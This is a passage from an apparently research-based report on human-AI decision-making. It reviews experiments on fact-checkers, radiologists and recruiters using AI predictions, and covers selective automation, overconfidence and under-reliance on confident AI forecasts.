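| No automation, predictions withheld | None | 0.65 every time | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Full automation, which needs no participants, scores 73.3%.

When the researchers withheld the predictions, they told participants what share of the statements they would judge were true. The share was 65% with no automation and 57% with selective automation. The stoplight policy divides predictions into three ranges (below 0.40, 0.40 to 0.67, and 0.68 or above) and shows the average for the range. An organisation could present these as red, yellow and green, but participants saw only the numbers.

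As in the earlier four-prediction example, it is best to automate more cases when people can't see the predictions. The lower cut-off moves further than the upper one because delegating more of the likely falsehoods would bring the share of true statements among delegated cases closer to one half, where people are least accurate.

Participants didn't judge the automated statements, so for the two policies with automation, the researchers combined participants' accuracy on the delegated statements with the AI's known accuracy on the automated ones.

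### What automation and disclosure added

The best policy was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than showing every prediction and letting participants decide every case (p < 0.001). Both policies show the exact prediction when it is between 0.33 and 0.69, so the gain comes from the other 55% of statements, where letting participants decide lowered accuracy by nearly five points.

Participants also contributed to accuracy, as the best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points (p < 0.001). Because they judged fewer than half of the statements, this overall gain implies that they were about 3.5 points more accurate than the AI on the ones they judged.

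Selective automation was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate when participants saw the AI's predictions for these statements than when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). The experiment was not designed to detect such a small effect, but its results are hard to reconcile with a gain of a full percentage point.

Showing people the exact predictions adds little accuracy because the curve is nearly straight over the range of delegated predictions. Suppose that half of the delegated statements have a prediction of 0.50 and half have 0.65. People who see the exact predictions are right 62% and 67% of the time, or 64.5% on average. People who see only the average prediction, about 0.57, are right 64% of the time. Seeing 0.65 instead of the average raises accuracy by 3 points, while seeing 0.50 lowers it by 2, for an average gain of half a point. Fewer than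 half of all statements are delegated, so overall accuracy rises by only about 0.2 points.

An organisation could therefore reasonably automate the confident cases and withhold the predictions for the rest. Withholding predictions also saved time in the experiment, because that policy automated more statements. Participants spent an average of 16 seconds per statement under it and 20 seconds under the policy that showed predictions, counting automated statements as zero seconds. Showing predictions did slightly better on the researchers' other measure of accuracy, the average distance between the reported probability and the truth, which was 0.332 with predictions shown and 0.338 with them withheld. This measure matters if the organisation wants to know how likely a statement is to be true, not just which answer is more likely.

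The predictions helped much more when people had to decide every case. Showing the exact prediction then raised accuracy by 3.5 points (p < 0.001), because participants saw the confident predictions and followed them often enough. The stoplight did just as well, scoring 0.2 points higher than the exact predictions (p = 0.72).

Each participant worked under all five policies, so habits from one could have carried over to the next. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the first policy each person encountered. The results were similar, except that the stoplight scored 74.3% and the exact predictions 72.1%. This gap could be due to chance, since the comparison used only a fifth of the data, but the gap is a reason not to treat the two as exactly equivalent. If the stoplight really were better, showing the exact prediction would not be the best policy when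 people have to decide.

### How good the forecasts were

No forecast was off by more than 1.6 points. The two policies with automation were easier to forecast closely, because more than half of each total came from the AI's accuracy on automated statements, which was already known. For these policies, an overall error of 0.2 points corresponds to an error of about 0.4 points on the delegated statements, which is still small.

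The stoplight is a harder test of the forecasts, because nobody in the first stage had seen its messages. Agarwal and colleagues compared the forecasts from their curve with those from a triage approach, which uses the accuracy of people who judged the same statements without a prediction. For participants who saw "0.24", the triage forecast was 61%, the curve forecast was 73%, and actual accuracy was 73%. For those who saw "0.81", the figures were 74%, 79% and 78%. The triage forecasts were too low because they ignore what people learn from the message.

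Two forecasts missed by more than chance would easily explain. Participants who saw every prediction and decided every case were right 73.5% of the time in the first stage but 72.3% in the second (p = 0.014). This drop doesn't count against the method's key assumption, because the policy was the same in both stages. The second stage was longer and used several AI fact-checkers, and participants spent slightly less time on each statement (44.6 seconds instead of 46.8). The curve estimated from first-stage data forecast a gain from automation of 1.7 points, but the observed gain was 2.6. When the researchers re-estimated the curve from second-stage data, it forecast a gain of 2.5 points.

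The other missed forecast does count against the assumption. Participants who saw no predictions and decided every case were right 68.9% of the time, compared with a forecast of 67.3% (p = 0.022). This is probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people, which, as explained earlier, makes the curve underestimate how well people do without predictions.

The data support this explanation. The researchers knew the AI's prediction for every statement, even when participants did not. Participants' accuracy, plotted against the hidden prediction, did not follow the straight line expected if they combined evidence correctly and their own evidence were independent of the AI's. Their unaided judgements were also weakly correlated with the AI's predictions, at 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Participants would have scored 73.5% without seeing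 any predictions if they and the AI had exactly the same information, but their actual score was much closer to the forecast that assumes no overlap.

Together, the two misses led the researchers to overestimate the value of AI assistance when people decide every case. They forecast a gain of 6.2 points from showing the predictions and observed 3.5. An organisation relying on such a forecast could pay more for the AI than it is worth. A joint test rejects the first-stage forecasts (p = 0.01) but not those from the second-stage curve (p = 0.17).

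The best policy is less sensitive to the problem. It remains best under the weaker condition that more exact information never reduces people's accuracy on average, and the researchers found no evidence against this. The curve was therefore more reliable for choosing a policy than for estimating how much the AI would help people who had to decide every case themselves.

### How much better participants could have done

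To measure the loss from combining information badly, Agarwal and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict whether a statement was true from two numbers, the AI's prediction and the probability reported by a participant who had seen that prediction. The model answers "true" if its estimate is above 0.5. To guard against overfitting, they chose its settings by how well it predicted whether statements it had not been trained on were true.

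This "optimal classifier" was right 75.3% of the time. Across both stages, participants who saw every prediction and decided every case were right 73.3% of the time. Using unrounded figures, the share of their errors that the classifier avoided is

(75.32 − 73.26) / (100 − 73.26) = 7.7%.

At least 7.7% of participants' errors therefore came from faulty updating. A person who reasoned correctly would do at least as well as the classifier, because she knows the AI's prediction and all the evidence behind her own report. The true share could be higher, since a single number from a slider doesn't capture all of that evidence. The remaining errors include some on statements that nobody could have judged correctly with the information they had, and some on statements whose official answer was wrong.

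The best policy scored 74.9%, within half a percentage point of the classifier. Where the AI was confident, the classifier did no better than the AI alone, so knowing a participant's answer helped little. Where the AI was uncertain, the classifier did no better than the participant. Selective automation already uses whichever of the AI and the participant is better in each range.

This is why asking participants first, and then combining their answers with the AI's prediction, would have added so little. In the earlier example with 100 claims, asking first helped because the fact-checker sometimes had conclusive evidence and the organisation could recognise it. In the experiment, 29% of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true, so that rating was weak grounds for overruling a confident AI. Asking first might be more useful with experts who can reliably tell when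 they have conclusive evidence.

### Effort

Participants in the first stage spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was 1 than when it was 0.5. Some of this difference may arise because the statements on which the AI is confident also seem to be easier for people. The second stage gives a cleaner comparison, because participants judged statements from the whole range both with and without predictions.

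Participants used outside sources for 63.0% of statements when they saw the predictions, compared with 69.4% when they didn't, a reduction of about 9%. They clicked the Google link for 37.2% of statements instead of 41.8%, a reduction of about 11%. Time per statement fell by about 8%, from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds. In the smaller comparison that uses only each participant's first policy, the estimated effect on time was close to zero but imprecise.

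Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much this loss of effort reduced the quality of participants' own signals. They used the answers of people who saw no predictions to measure how informative a person's signal was at each level of effort, then applied this relationship to the effort of people who saw them. The table shows the estimated effect of disclosure. The last column gives the change in how often a participant would be right using only her own signal.

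| AI prediction | Time per statement | Use of outside sources | Accuracy of own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 points | −2.7 points |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | −1.0 seconds | −2.9 points | +0.2 points |
| Above 0.75 | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 points | −0.3 points |
| All statements | −3.7 seconds | −6.4 points | −0.1 points |

Only the 2.7-point loss in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants cut back most when the AI was confident that a statement was true, but their own signals hardly got worse. The researchers suggest that predictions below 0.25 had a larger effect because they are rare and so change people's beliefs more. This explanation is a guess, and the analysis was not preregistered.

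The estimate also assumes that time, clicks and reported use of sources capture every way a prediction affects what people find out. If a prediction made participants read less carefully but spend just as long on a statement, the researchers would have missed the effect. Even so, effort crowd-out seems to explain little of participants' poor performance on confident predictions. They had nearly as much information as they would have had without the AI, but they combined it badly with the AI's prediction.

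AI predictions may crowd out more human effort in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment in which more precise AI predictions reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%. A drop that large could create the peak in the accuracy curve that was absent in this experiment.

### Lay participants and neutral statements

Participants were members of the public who were paid a few cents per answer and had spent less than an hour on the task. Professional fact-checkers would probably find better evidence and might know better when to trust it. Both would change the curve and could lead an organisation to automate less. Participants who understood the instructions better were more accurate, but separate policies for stronger and weaker groups would have raised forecast accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

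Some participants may have secretly consulted their own AI. In surveys of Prolific users from around that time, fewer than 10% said they often used AI in studies. The weak correlation between unaided answers and GPT-4o's predictions also suggests this wasn't widespread.

The experiment's conditions favoured the method. Participants knew that the AI was calibrated and how common true statements were. They also saw the correct answer each time, whereas people in many jobs do not.

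How people get their evidence may also affect the curve. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 non-experts claims from professional fact-checking sites, along with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents they could open. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, regardless of whether the AI was correct or certain. In an early trial, some people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make them consider it. If an organisation puts good evidence next to each prediction, people might be more accurate when the AI is uncertain but pay less attention to it when it is confident.

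Real claims are often harder to check than those in FEVEROUS. Aly and colleagues note that the database leaves out cherry-picking, where someone uses facts that are true in isolation to support a misleading conclusion. Many real claims are also political. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), people judged political news headlines with help from a language model that correctly identified 90% of the false ones. The model's help did not significantly improve their ability to tell accurate headlines from inaccurate ones, although fact-checks written by humans did. Political loyalty is one possible reason, but participants in that study also didn't receive calibrated probabilities, so the two experiments differ in more than their subject matter.

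### Errors in the labels

Some of the labels used as correct answers were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 random statements, disagreed with the label on three and couldn't settle the answer for another three. They later examined 20 statements on which a much newer AI model's answer differed from the label, and judged the label wrong or ambiguous in 12.

Such errors are common in fact-checking databases. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 claims from 14 other collections and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. In FEVEROUS, two annotators who labelled the same claim had an agreement score of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.92 when they picked the same evidence, so they disagreed mainly about which evidence to use. Some annotators overlooked a wrong detail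 in a long claim, miscounted the entries in a table or failed to find the relevant page.

Random errors in the labels would affect people and the AI equally. With 6% of labels reversed at random, every difference in accuracy between two policies would appear 12% smaller than it was, but the ranking would stay the same. Errors that depend on how hard a claim is to check are a bigger problem. If an annotator missed a wrong detail and labelled a false claim "true", a participant who found the detail would be marked wrong and miss the 35 cents paid for a correct answer. GPT-4o's predictions were calibrated to the labels, including the mistaken ones. Such errors would therefore make participants look worse relative to the AI than they were, and would exaggerate the case for automation. A check of 50 statements is too small to show by how much.

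## Why people under-respond, and where they over-respond instead

Participants in the fact-checking experiment overruled confident AI predictions too often, either because they underrated the AI or overrated their own research. Both errors look the same on the accuracy curve, so the researchers had to estimate what people would have believed without the AI.

### Recovering the fact-checkers' own signals

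In the radiology study, some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could compare the two reports. No fact-checker judged the same statement twice, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the whole range of answers from people who saw the AI's predictions with the range from people who didn't.

The researchers started with the answers participants gave without seeing predictions. They had told these participants only that 65% of the statements were true, so differences between reports reflected what participants knew or found out themselves. For each reported probability, the researchers then checked how often the statements were true. For example, if 80% of the statements rated at 0.95 were true, a report of 0.95 would count as an own signal of 0.8. This separates how strong people's evidence was from how strong they thought it was.

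The researchers next worked out what own signals people had when they saw a prediction. They estimated how own signals varied with the correct answer, the AI's prediction and three measures of effort (time spent, clicks on the Google link and reported use of outside sources). They then simulated 100,000 own signals for people who saw predictions, based on the effort those people had made. If someone investigated less because the AI was confident, her simulated own signal is weaker, so the researchers don't count the lost information as a reasoning error.

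Finally, the researchers matched own signals to reports by rank. They assumed that, among people who see the same prediction, a higher own signal always leads to a higher report. Suppose 30% of the people who see "0.8" have own signals below 0.6, and 30% of them report a probability below 0.75. Someone who sees "0.8" and whose own signal is exactly 0.6 must then report 0.75. Repeating this for other values gives the report for every combination of own signal and prediction. The Bayesian benchmark for each combination is the probability that the statement is true, which the researchers estimated from the same simulated data.

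### Mostly overconfidence

Participants' reports responded much more strongly to their own signals than the benchmark did, and only slightly less strongly to the AI's prediction, with the other input held fixed in each case.

The researchers calculated how accurate participants would be with one error removed. Correcting overconfidence alone would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting AI neglect alone would raise it by 0.1. Perfect reasoning would raise it by 2.2. The two separate gains needn't add up to 2.2, because each correction leaves the other error in place.

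The Grether weights for the same participants, 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on their own signals, suggest a somewhat larger role for AI neglect. The ratio of the two weights, which determines people's answers here, should be 1 but was 0.5. Lowering the weight on their own signals to 1 would raise the ratio to 0.8, while raising the weight on the AI to 1 would raise it to about 0.63. Overconfidence matters more than AI neglect by either method, but the figure of 0.1 depends on the more flexible estimate.

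Participants' reports also looked overconfident in the raw data. In the first stage of the experiment, 16% of the statements they rated as certainly true were false. The mismatch between reports and facts was worst among people who hadn't used outside sources and presumably had the weakest evidence.

Carelessness could account for part of this. If some participants dragged the slider to one end without much thought, their extreme reports would often be wrong, and the method would count those errors as overconfidence. The method also assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers did not preregister this analysis.

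Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) tested this mechanism more directly by experimentally varying how much people overestimated the accuracy of their beliefs. Those who overestimated it more revised their beliefs less when they received new information. In the paper's model, a person who is too sure of what she knows sees little value in learning more, and if paying attention takes effort, she also takes in less of the new information.

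### Amateurs and professionals

The radiologists seem to have had the opposite problem, with estimated weights of about a quarter on the AI and just under 0.9 on their own signals. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. In the interview with Krass, Moehring said that radiologists learn how much weight their own readings deserve because they spend much of their time judging X-rays.

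The two sets of weights are hard to compare, however, because the studies measured people's own signals differently. The fact-checking study corrected people's unaided reports for overconfidence before estimating the weights, while the main radiology estimate used uncorrected reports. Suppose a radiologist says there is a 5% chance of a disease in cases where the true figure is 15%. She is overconfident, but the radiology model treats 5% as the correct reading of her evidence. The model can show whether she discounts her own report once she sees the AI's prediction, but not whether that report was too extreme to begin with.

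There are other reasons to doubt that the radiologists distrusted the AI. Few of them called it inaccurate, and once the researchers recalibrated the reports, the radiologists no longer seemed to favour their own judgement. Martin found that better-calibrated radiologists gained slightly more from the AI. That result was fragile, but it also suggests that overconfidence matters among professionals.

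Amateurs can also under-respond to AI advice. Kovach and colleagues had 377 people judge ages from photographs. Like the fact-checkers, they were members of the public. On their own they were right 61.8% of the time, and the AI was right 76.3% of the time. Seeing the AI's recommendation raised their accuracy to only 66.2%, and the AI alone was still more accurate than 91% of them. They left their probability unchanged in 78.6% of cases. The estimated weights were 0.51 on the AI and 0.78 on their own first report, which meets the radiology paper's definition of AI neglect.

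These participants may also have been overconfident. Of 25 equal ranges of probability, they used the top one, 96% to 100%, most often. A weight of 0.78 doesn't rule out overconfidence, because it applies to their uncorrected first reports. If those reports were twice as extreme in log-odds as the evidence justified, a weight of 0.78 would amount to 1.56 on the evidence, close to the fact-checkers' 1.6.

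At the end of the study, participants estimated on average that the AI had been right 67% or 68% of the time, when the correct figure was 76%. An AI that is right 76% of the time provides evidence of about 3.2 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 at 67%. In log-odds, underrating the AI this much is equivalent to giving its evidence a weight of about 0.6. This rough calculation suggests that most of the apparent neglect could come from a mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy and not from faulty reasoning. Participants who had been told the correct figure still gave an average estimate of 68%.

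The same study shows that both errors can occur together. Kovach and colleagues estimated how far each participant moved towards the AI when it contradicted them. On their scale, 0 means not moving at all, and the average was 0.34. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 20 points higher moved about 0.07 more, and those who were 20 points more confident in their own first answers moved about 0.06 less.

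The conjecture about professionals and amateurs therefore remains untested. The two central experiments also differed in their tasks, how common "yes" cases were, and how much the AI's information overlapped with people's own. A fair comparison would give professionals and amateurs the same cases and the same AI, and measure both groups' own signals the same way.

### Why confident predictions are the ones wasted

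Overconfidence does little harm when the AI is uncertain, because people should then rely on their own evidence anyway. It does more harm as the AI becomes more confident. A person with the fact-checkers' weights overrules the AI when her contrary evidence is more than half as strong as the AI's in log-odds, that is, when the odds from her evidence exceed the square root of the AI's odds. She should overrule it only when her evidence is stronger than the AI's. The table shows the range in which she wrongly overrules the AI, assuming half of all cases are "yes".

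| AI prediction | AI's odds for "yes" | Contrary evidence that leads to a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | From 1.2 to 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | From 2 to 4 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | From 3 to 9 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | From 4.4 to 19 to 1 |

When the AI's confidence is 0.6, a person who under-responds to it goes wrong only if her own evidence falls in a very narrow range. At 0.95, any moderate to strong contrary evidence will mislead her. The losses shrink again close to certainty, because people rarely find strong evidence against an AI that is almost always right.

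This calculation uses the same weights for every prediction. Other research suggests that people give evidence less weight as it gets stronger, which would make the problem worse. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but are unsure how far. Because people know their estimate of its strength is imperfect, they adjust it towards the typical strength, and so make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence.

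The researchers tested this with two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. A computer picked a deck at random and showed the participant the suit of one card from it, and the participant gave the probability that the card came from each deck. Earlier experiments like this had used only fairly strong evidence, where the card indicated the right deck at least 60% of the time. Augenblick and colleagues used 16 strengths, from 50.5% to about 95%. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, so people could see which deck was more likely but couldn't easily calculate how likely.

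Almost all of the 500 participants updated in the right direction. They treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. If S is the true strength in log-odds, the average perceived strength was close to

0.88 × S^0.76.

An exponent below 1 means perceived strength rises more slowly than true strength. The next table shows what the formula implies when both decks are equally likely at the start.

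| Correct probability | Weight on the evidence | Probability implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.29 | 0.56 |
| 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

People switched from over-inferring to under-inferring at about 0.64. The effect was larger among those with less practice at the task and those who did worse on a short test of careful reasoning. A follow-up with another 500 people found the same pattern when the decks were not equally likely.

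Augenblick and colleagues also looked for the pattern outside card games. They asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chances of winning as a game went on. The fans made too much of baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and too little of baskets late in the fourth, which are strong evidence. Prices in sports betting and stock options similarly moved too much long before the outcome and generally too little close to it.

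People can read the strength of the evidence directly from an AI prediction such as "0.95", whereas participants in the card experiment had to work out how strong each card was. This may be why the fact-checkers, who knew that the AI was calibrated, responded to changes in its prediction by nearly the right amount. Under-inference from strong signals therefore can't explain much of what went wrong in the fact-checking experiment, at least with regard to the AI's evidence.

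A tendency to shade every estimate of strength towards a typical value could help explain the fact-checkers' overconfidence, because it would lead people to make too much of weak evidence. The fact-checkers' own evidence was mostly weak. Without the AI, they were right 68.9% of the time, only 3.5 percentage points more than if they had always answered "true". Neither study tested this explanation, and a weight of 1.6 is more than the card experiment would predict except for very weak evidence.

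Confident predictions are also wasted if people never see how confident the AI is. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, the AI gave the same message, "More likely Over 21", whether its internal probability was 0.51 or 0.99. Participants responded to its most confident predictions in much the same way as to the others. On average, they stopped reacting to "Over 21" once their own probability that the person was over 21 was above about 0.62, and to "Under 21" once it was below about 0.31. Someone whose probability is 0.7 should become more certain when an informative AI agrees, but these participants seem to have taken agreement as a reason not to change their answers. This kind of under-response doesn't change any yes/no answers, but it makes the reported probabilities less useful.

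The participants adjusted their views most when the AI contradicted one they had seemed sure of. Kovach and colleagues found signs of the same pattern when they re-analysed the radiologists' reports. When the AI's prediction was below 0.33 or above 0.66, radiologists adjusted their reports more if it contradicted an extreme first report than if their first report was in the middle. People do respond to confident predictions that contradict their views, but often too little to change their answer.

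### Under-reliance and over-reliance in other studies

Many studies have no probabilities to compare with a benchmark, and instead count how often people reject correct advice (under-reliance) or accept wrong advice (over-reliance). These are not the same as under- and over-response. If an AI is right on 90 of 100 claims and a person has no better evidence, she should follow it every time. She will then accept ten wrong answers, which such a study will count as over-reliance even though she made no error of reasoning.

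The broadest evidence tentatively favours under-response in decision tasks. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to losses when the AI alone outperformed people, and to gains when people alone outperformed the AI. In yes/no tasks, people who can see an AI's answers and still do worse than it are overruling it too readily. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their AI systems were much weaker than current ones.

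Experts who choose when to use an AI can do better than either people or the AI alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found this in 24 matches of a question-answering game, in which 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents. The players made 387 decisions about whether to hand a question to an AI before seeing its answer, and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer they had seen. They missed correct AI suggestions in 3.7% of opportunities and were misled by wrong ones in 1.5%.

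Both rates are low, and they don't suggest that experts generally distrust outside advice. But under-reliance rose to 60.7% when an AI suggestion agreed with a player's initial wrong answer, which Gor and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. When a player and an AI disagreed, the models' stated confidence was little better than chance at showing who was right. A player who ignored it in those cases was not under-responding, since people should give weight to a confident prediction only if the confidence is informative.

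The clearest example of apparent over-reliance in fact-checking is an experiment with 2,159 Americans and an old version of ChatGPT. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports that participants who saw ChatGPT's verdicts were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe true headlines that it had wrongly labelled false. They were also 9.12 points more likely to believe false headlines for which its verdict was uncertain. The paper treats both changes as harmful, which they were for those headlines.

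But a person who reasoned correctly might have shifted their beliefs in the same direction. Half of the 40 headlines were true. ChatGPT called 22 of them false, and 18 of those were false, so its "false" verdict was good evidence. It was unsure about 15 headlines, of which 13 were true, so "unsure" was good evidence that a headline was true. The paper reports no significant fall in belief for the 18 headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false. People seem to have underused its most reliable verdicts, although many may have already disbelieved those headlines.

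The radiologists provide stronger evidence of harmful over-response. They did worse with the AI's uncertain predictions than without them, apparently because they double-counted information they already had.

Psychologists had named both tendencies long before these experiments. Linda Skitka and colleagues wrote about "automation bias" in 1999, when people were worried that users would follow an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is better than the alternative. Both terms are still common, but they don't explain the behavior they describe. A fact-checker who overrules a good AI because she trusts her own research too much looks averse to algorithms, even if her opinion of the AI is accurate.

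Under-response may have little to do with AI in particular. Kovach and colleagues cite a long line of psychological research reporting that people also give too little weight to advice from other people. They re-analysed data from a 2022 experiment in which lay participants received identical advice under two labels, "human" and "AI", and found that participants updated in much the same way under both. If this holds more widely, making people more comfortable with AI will not solve under-response.

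### What predicts the direction

Whether people trust an AI too much or too little depends partly on what they expected of it, because they are slow to revise their expectations. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. After seeing how it performed, participants updated their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes.

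Slow learning can lead to errors in either direction. Suppose one person expects an AI to be right 50% of the time and another expects 90%, and each holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. The first then sees the AI get nine out of ten answers right, and the second sees it get five out of ten right. Both should now believe that the AI is right 70% of the time. If they adjust their beliefs by only half as much as they should, the first will believe 60% and overrule the AI too often, while the second will believe 80% and follow it too often.

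Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. A person who finds a chatbot excellent at grammar may therefore expect too much of its travel advice. This is a particular risk with general-purpose systems, which are much better at some tasks than others. The result concerns beliefs about the AI as a whole, so it doesn't show that people would also move half as far as they should when given a probability for a single case.

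In the experiments with calibrated predictions, under-response did the most harm when the AI was confident and people overrated contrary evidence of their own. They would have had less to overrate if they had found nothing relevant. This may be why advice that contradicts people sometimes works. In the photograph task, people formed their first impressions in a median of four seconds, and even those who seemed certain changed their answers a lot on average when the AI disagreed. An impression formed that quickly may be easier to give up than a conclusion reached after a web search, though no experiment here compared the two.

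Over-response is more likely when the AI's evidence is weak, when it repeats what people already know, or when people have come to expect too much of the AI. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The card experiments firmly establish that people make too much of weak evidence, but this will rarely change a yes/no answer, because treating 0.55 as 0.56 matters only if the case was already very close. Overlapping information clearly did harm in the radiology experiment, but researchers have not tested as directly how often it does so elsewhere. One experiment documents the carry-over of expectations well, but it used scripted AI answers.

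Several of these conditions can apply at once, so an organisation can't be sure from the type of work alone whether people under-respond or over-respond. If it knows the correct answers and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, it can check its records for cases with similar AI predictions where people overruled the AI. If people were right in less than half of those cases, they overrule the AI too readily in that range of predictions. In the earlier 200-claim example, the fact-checker was right on only 31% of the claims where she overruled a prediction of 0.9.

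To detect over-response, an organisation also needs to know what people would have answered without the AI. It can ask them for a first answer before showing the prediction, at least for a sample of cases. If people who then switch to the AI's answer are wrong more than half the time, they would have done better to keep their own. The same staff may under-respond when the AI is confident and over-respond when it is uncertain, so an organisation that averages over all predictions could miss both problems.

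## When showing the prediction makes decisions worse

The radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain predictions, apparently because they counted shared information twice. A prediction can also worsen the decisions of someone who reasons perfectly, either because she investigates less once the AI has given her an answer or because she wants something different from what the organisation wants. In either case, the organisation may do better by withholding the prediction or using a less informative AI.

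### A better AI can mean less investigation

In Athey and colleagues' model of who should have authority over a decision, the AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the employee can learn more about the options if she makes an effort. She has a reason to make that effort only if her findings might settle the decision.

Suppose her findings count only when the AI fails to reach an answer, in which case they are worth 10 to her, and the effort of investigating is equivalent to a loss of 2. If the AI fails half the time, investigating is worth 5 on average, so she does it. If it fails one time in ten, investigating is worth only 1, so she doesn't. An organisation that needs her effort may therefore leave the decision with her, spend less on making the AI reliable, or even adopt a biased AI. Automating the decision can't solve this problem, because she would then have no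 reason to investigate.

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), modelled a recruiter who sees an AI prediction and then decides whether a job candidate is good enough. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. She can follow the AI, which is worth max(x, 1−x), or she can pay a cost C to find out the right answer for certain, which is worth 1−C. She therefore investigates only if x is between C and 1−C, and her accuracy curve is:

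V(x) = 1 if x is between C and 1−C, and max(x, 1−x) otherwise.

Suppose C is 0.2. If an AI always predicts either 0.25 or 0.75, she investigates every candidate and never makes a mistake. If a better AI always predicts either 0.15 or 0.85, she follows it every time and makes a mistake on 15% of candidates. The table shows the model's results for AIs whose predictions vary more from candidate to candidate, assuming half of the candidates are good.

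| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates she investigates | Her accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

Her accuracy falls and then rises again as the AI improves. It starts at 100% only because investigating always reveals the truth. When investigations are less reliable, Dell'Acqua expects a J-shaped relationship instead of a U-shaped one.

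The accuracy curve in this model is flat in the middle and drops sharply at both edges of the flat part, so it is not convex. If the organisation withholds the predictions, the recruiter investigates everyone and is always right. Automation would not improve accuracy, because she already gives the AI's answer in the cases she doesn't investigate.

Underrating the AI helps in this model. A recruiter who treats a prediction of 0.85 as 0.75 will investigate when she otherwise wouldn't, and she will find the right answer. As Dell'Acqua points out, the model leaves out people who overrule an AI that is more accurate than they are. Those people matter a great deal in the accompanying experiment.

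### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform, at their usual hourly rates, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, considering only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each application, which let the platform record what they looked at and for how long.

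The recruiters worked with no AI or with one of three AIs, which recommended whether to interview each candidate. One AI was right about 75% of the time, another was right about 85% of the time, and the third reported the right answer. The instructions told recruiters how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications without it and then eight with it, and received feedback on all twelve. The main results come from the other 32 applications, on which recruiters received no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The estimates in the table adjust for differences between recruiters.

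| AI | Recommendations followed | Accuracy of recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker of the two imperfect AIs were one percentage point more accurate than those with the better one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The evidence is stronger on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on that scale (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

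The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters spent 38% less time per application with the 85% AI than with the 75% one. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this drop of nearly 40% with the roughly 10% reduction in effort among their fact-checkers, but the fact-checking figure compares people who saw predictions with people who didn't. The equivalent comparison for the recruiters, between the 85% AI and no AI, is a drop of only 7%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The weaker AI seems to have made recruiters spend more time than they would have alone. The model doesn't predict this for someone who would investigate every candidate anyway. The number of clicks also hardly differed between the groups.

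Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the results. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, but they were right only about 74% of the time. They overruled the AI on about a quarter of the applications and, judging from the figures in the table, were right in only about 30% of those cases. Recruiters with the 75% AI overruled it on almost half of the applications and were right about half the time, so overruling it barely changed their accuracy.

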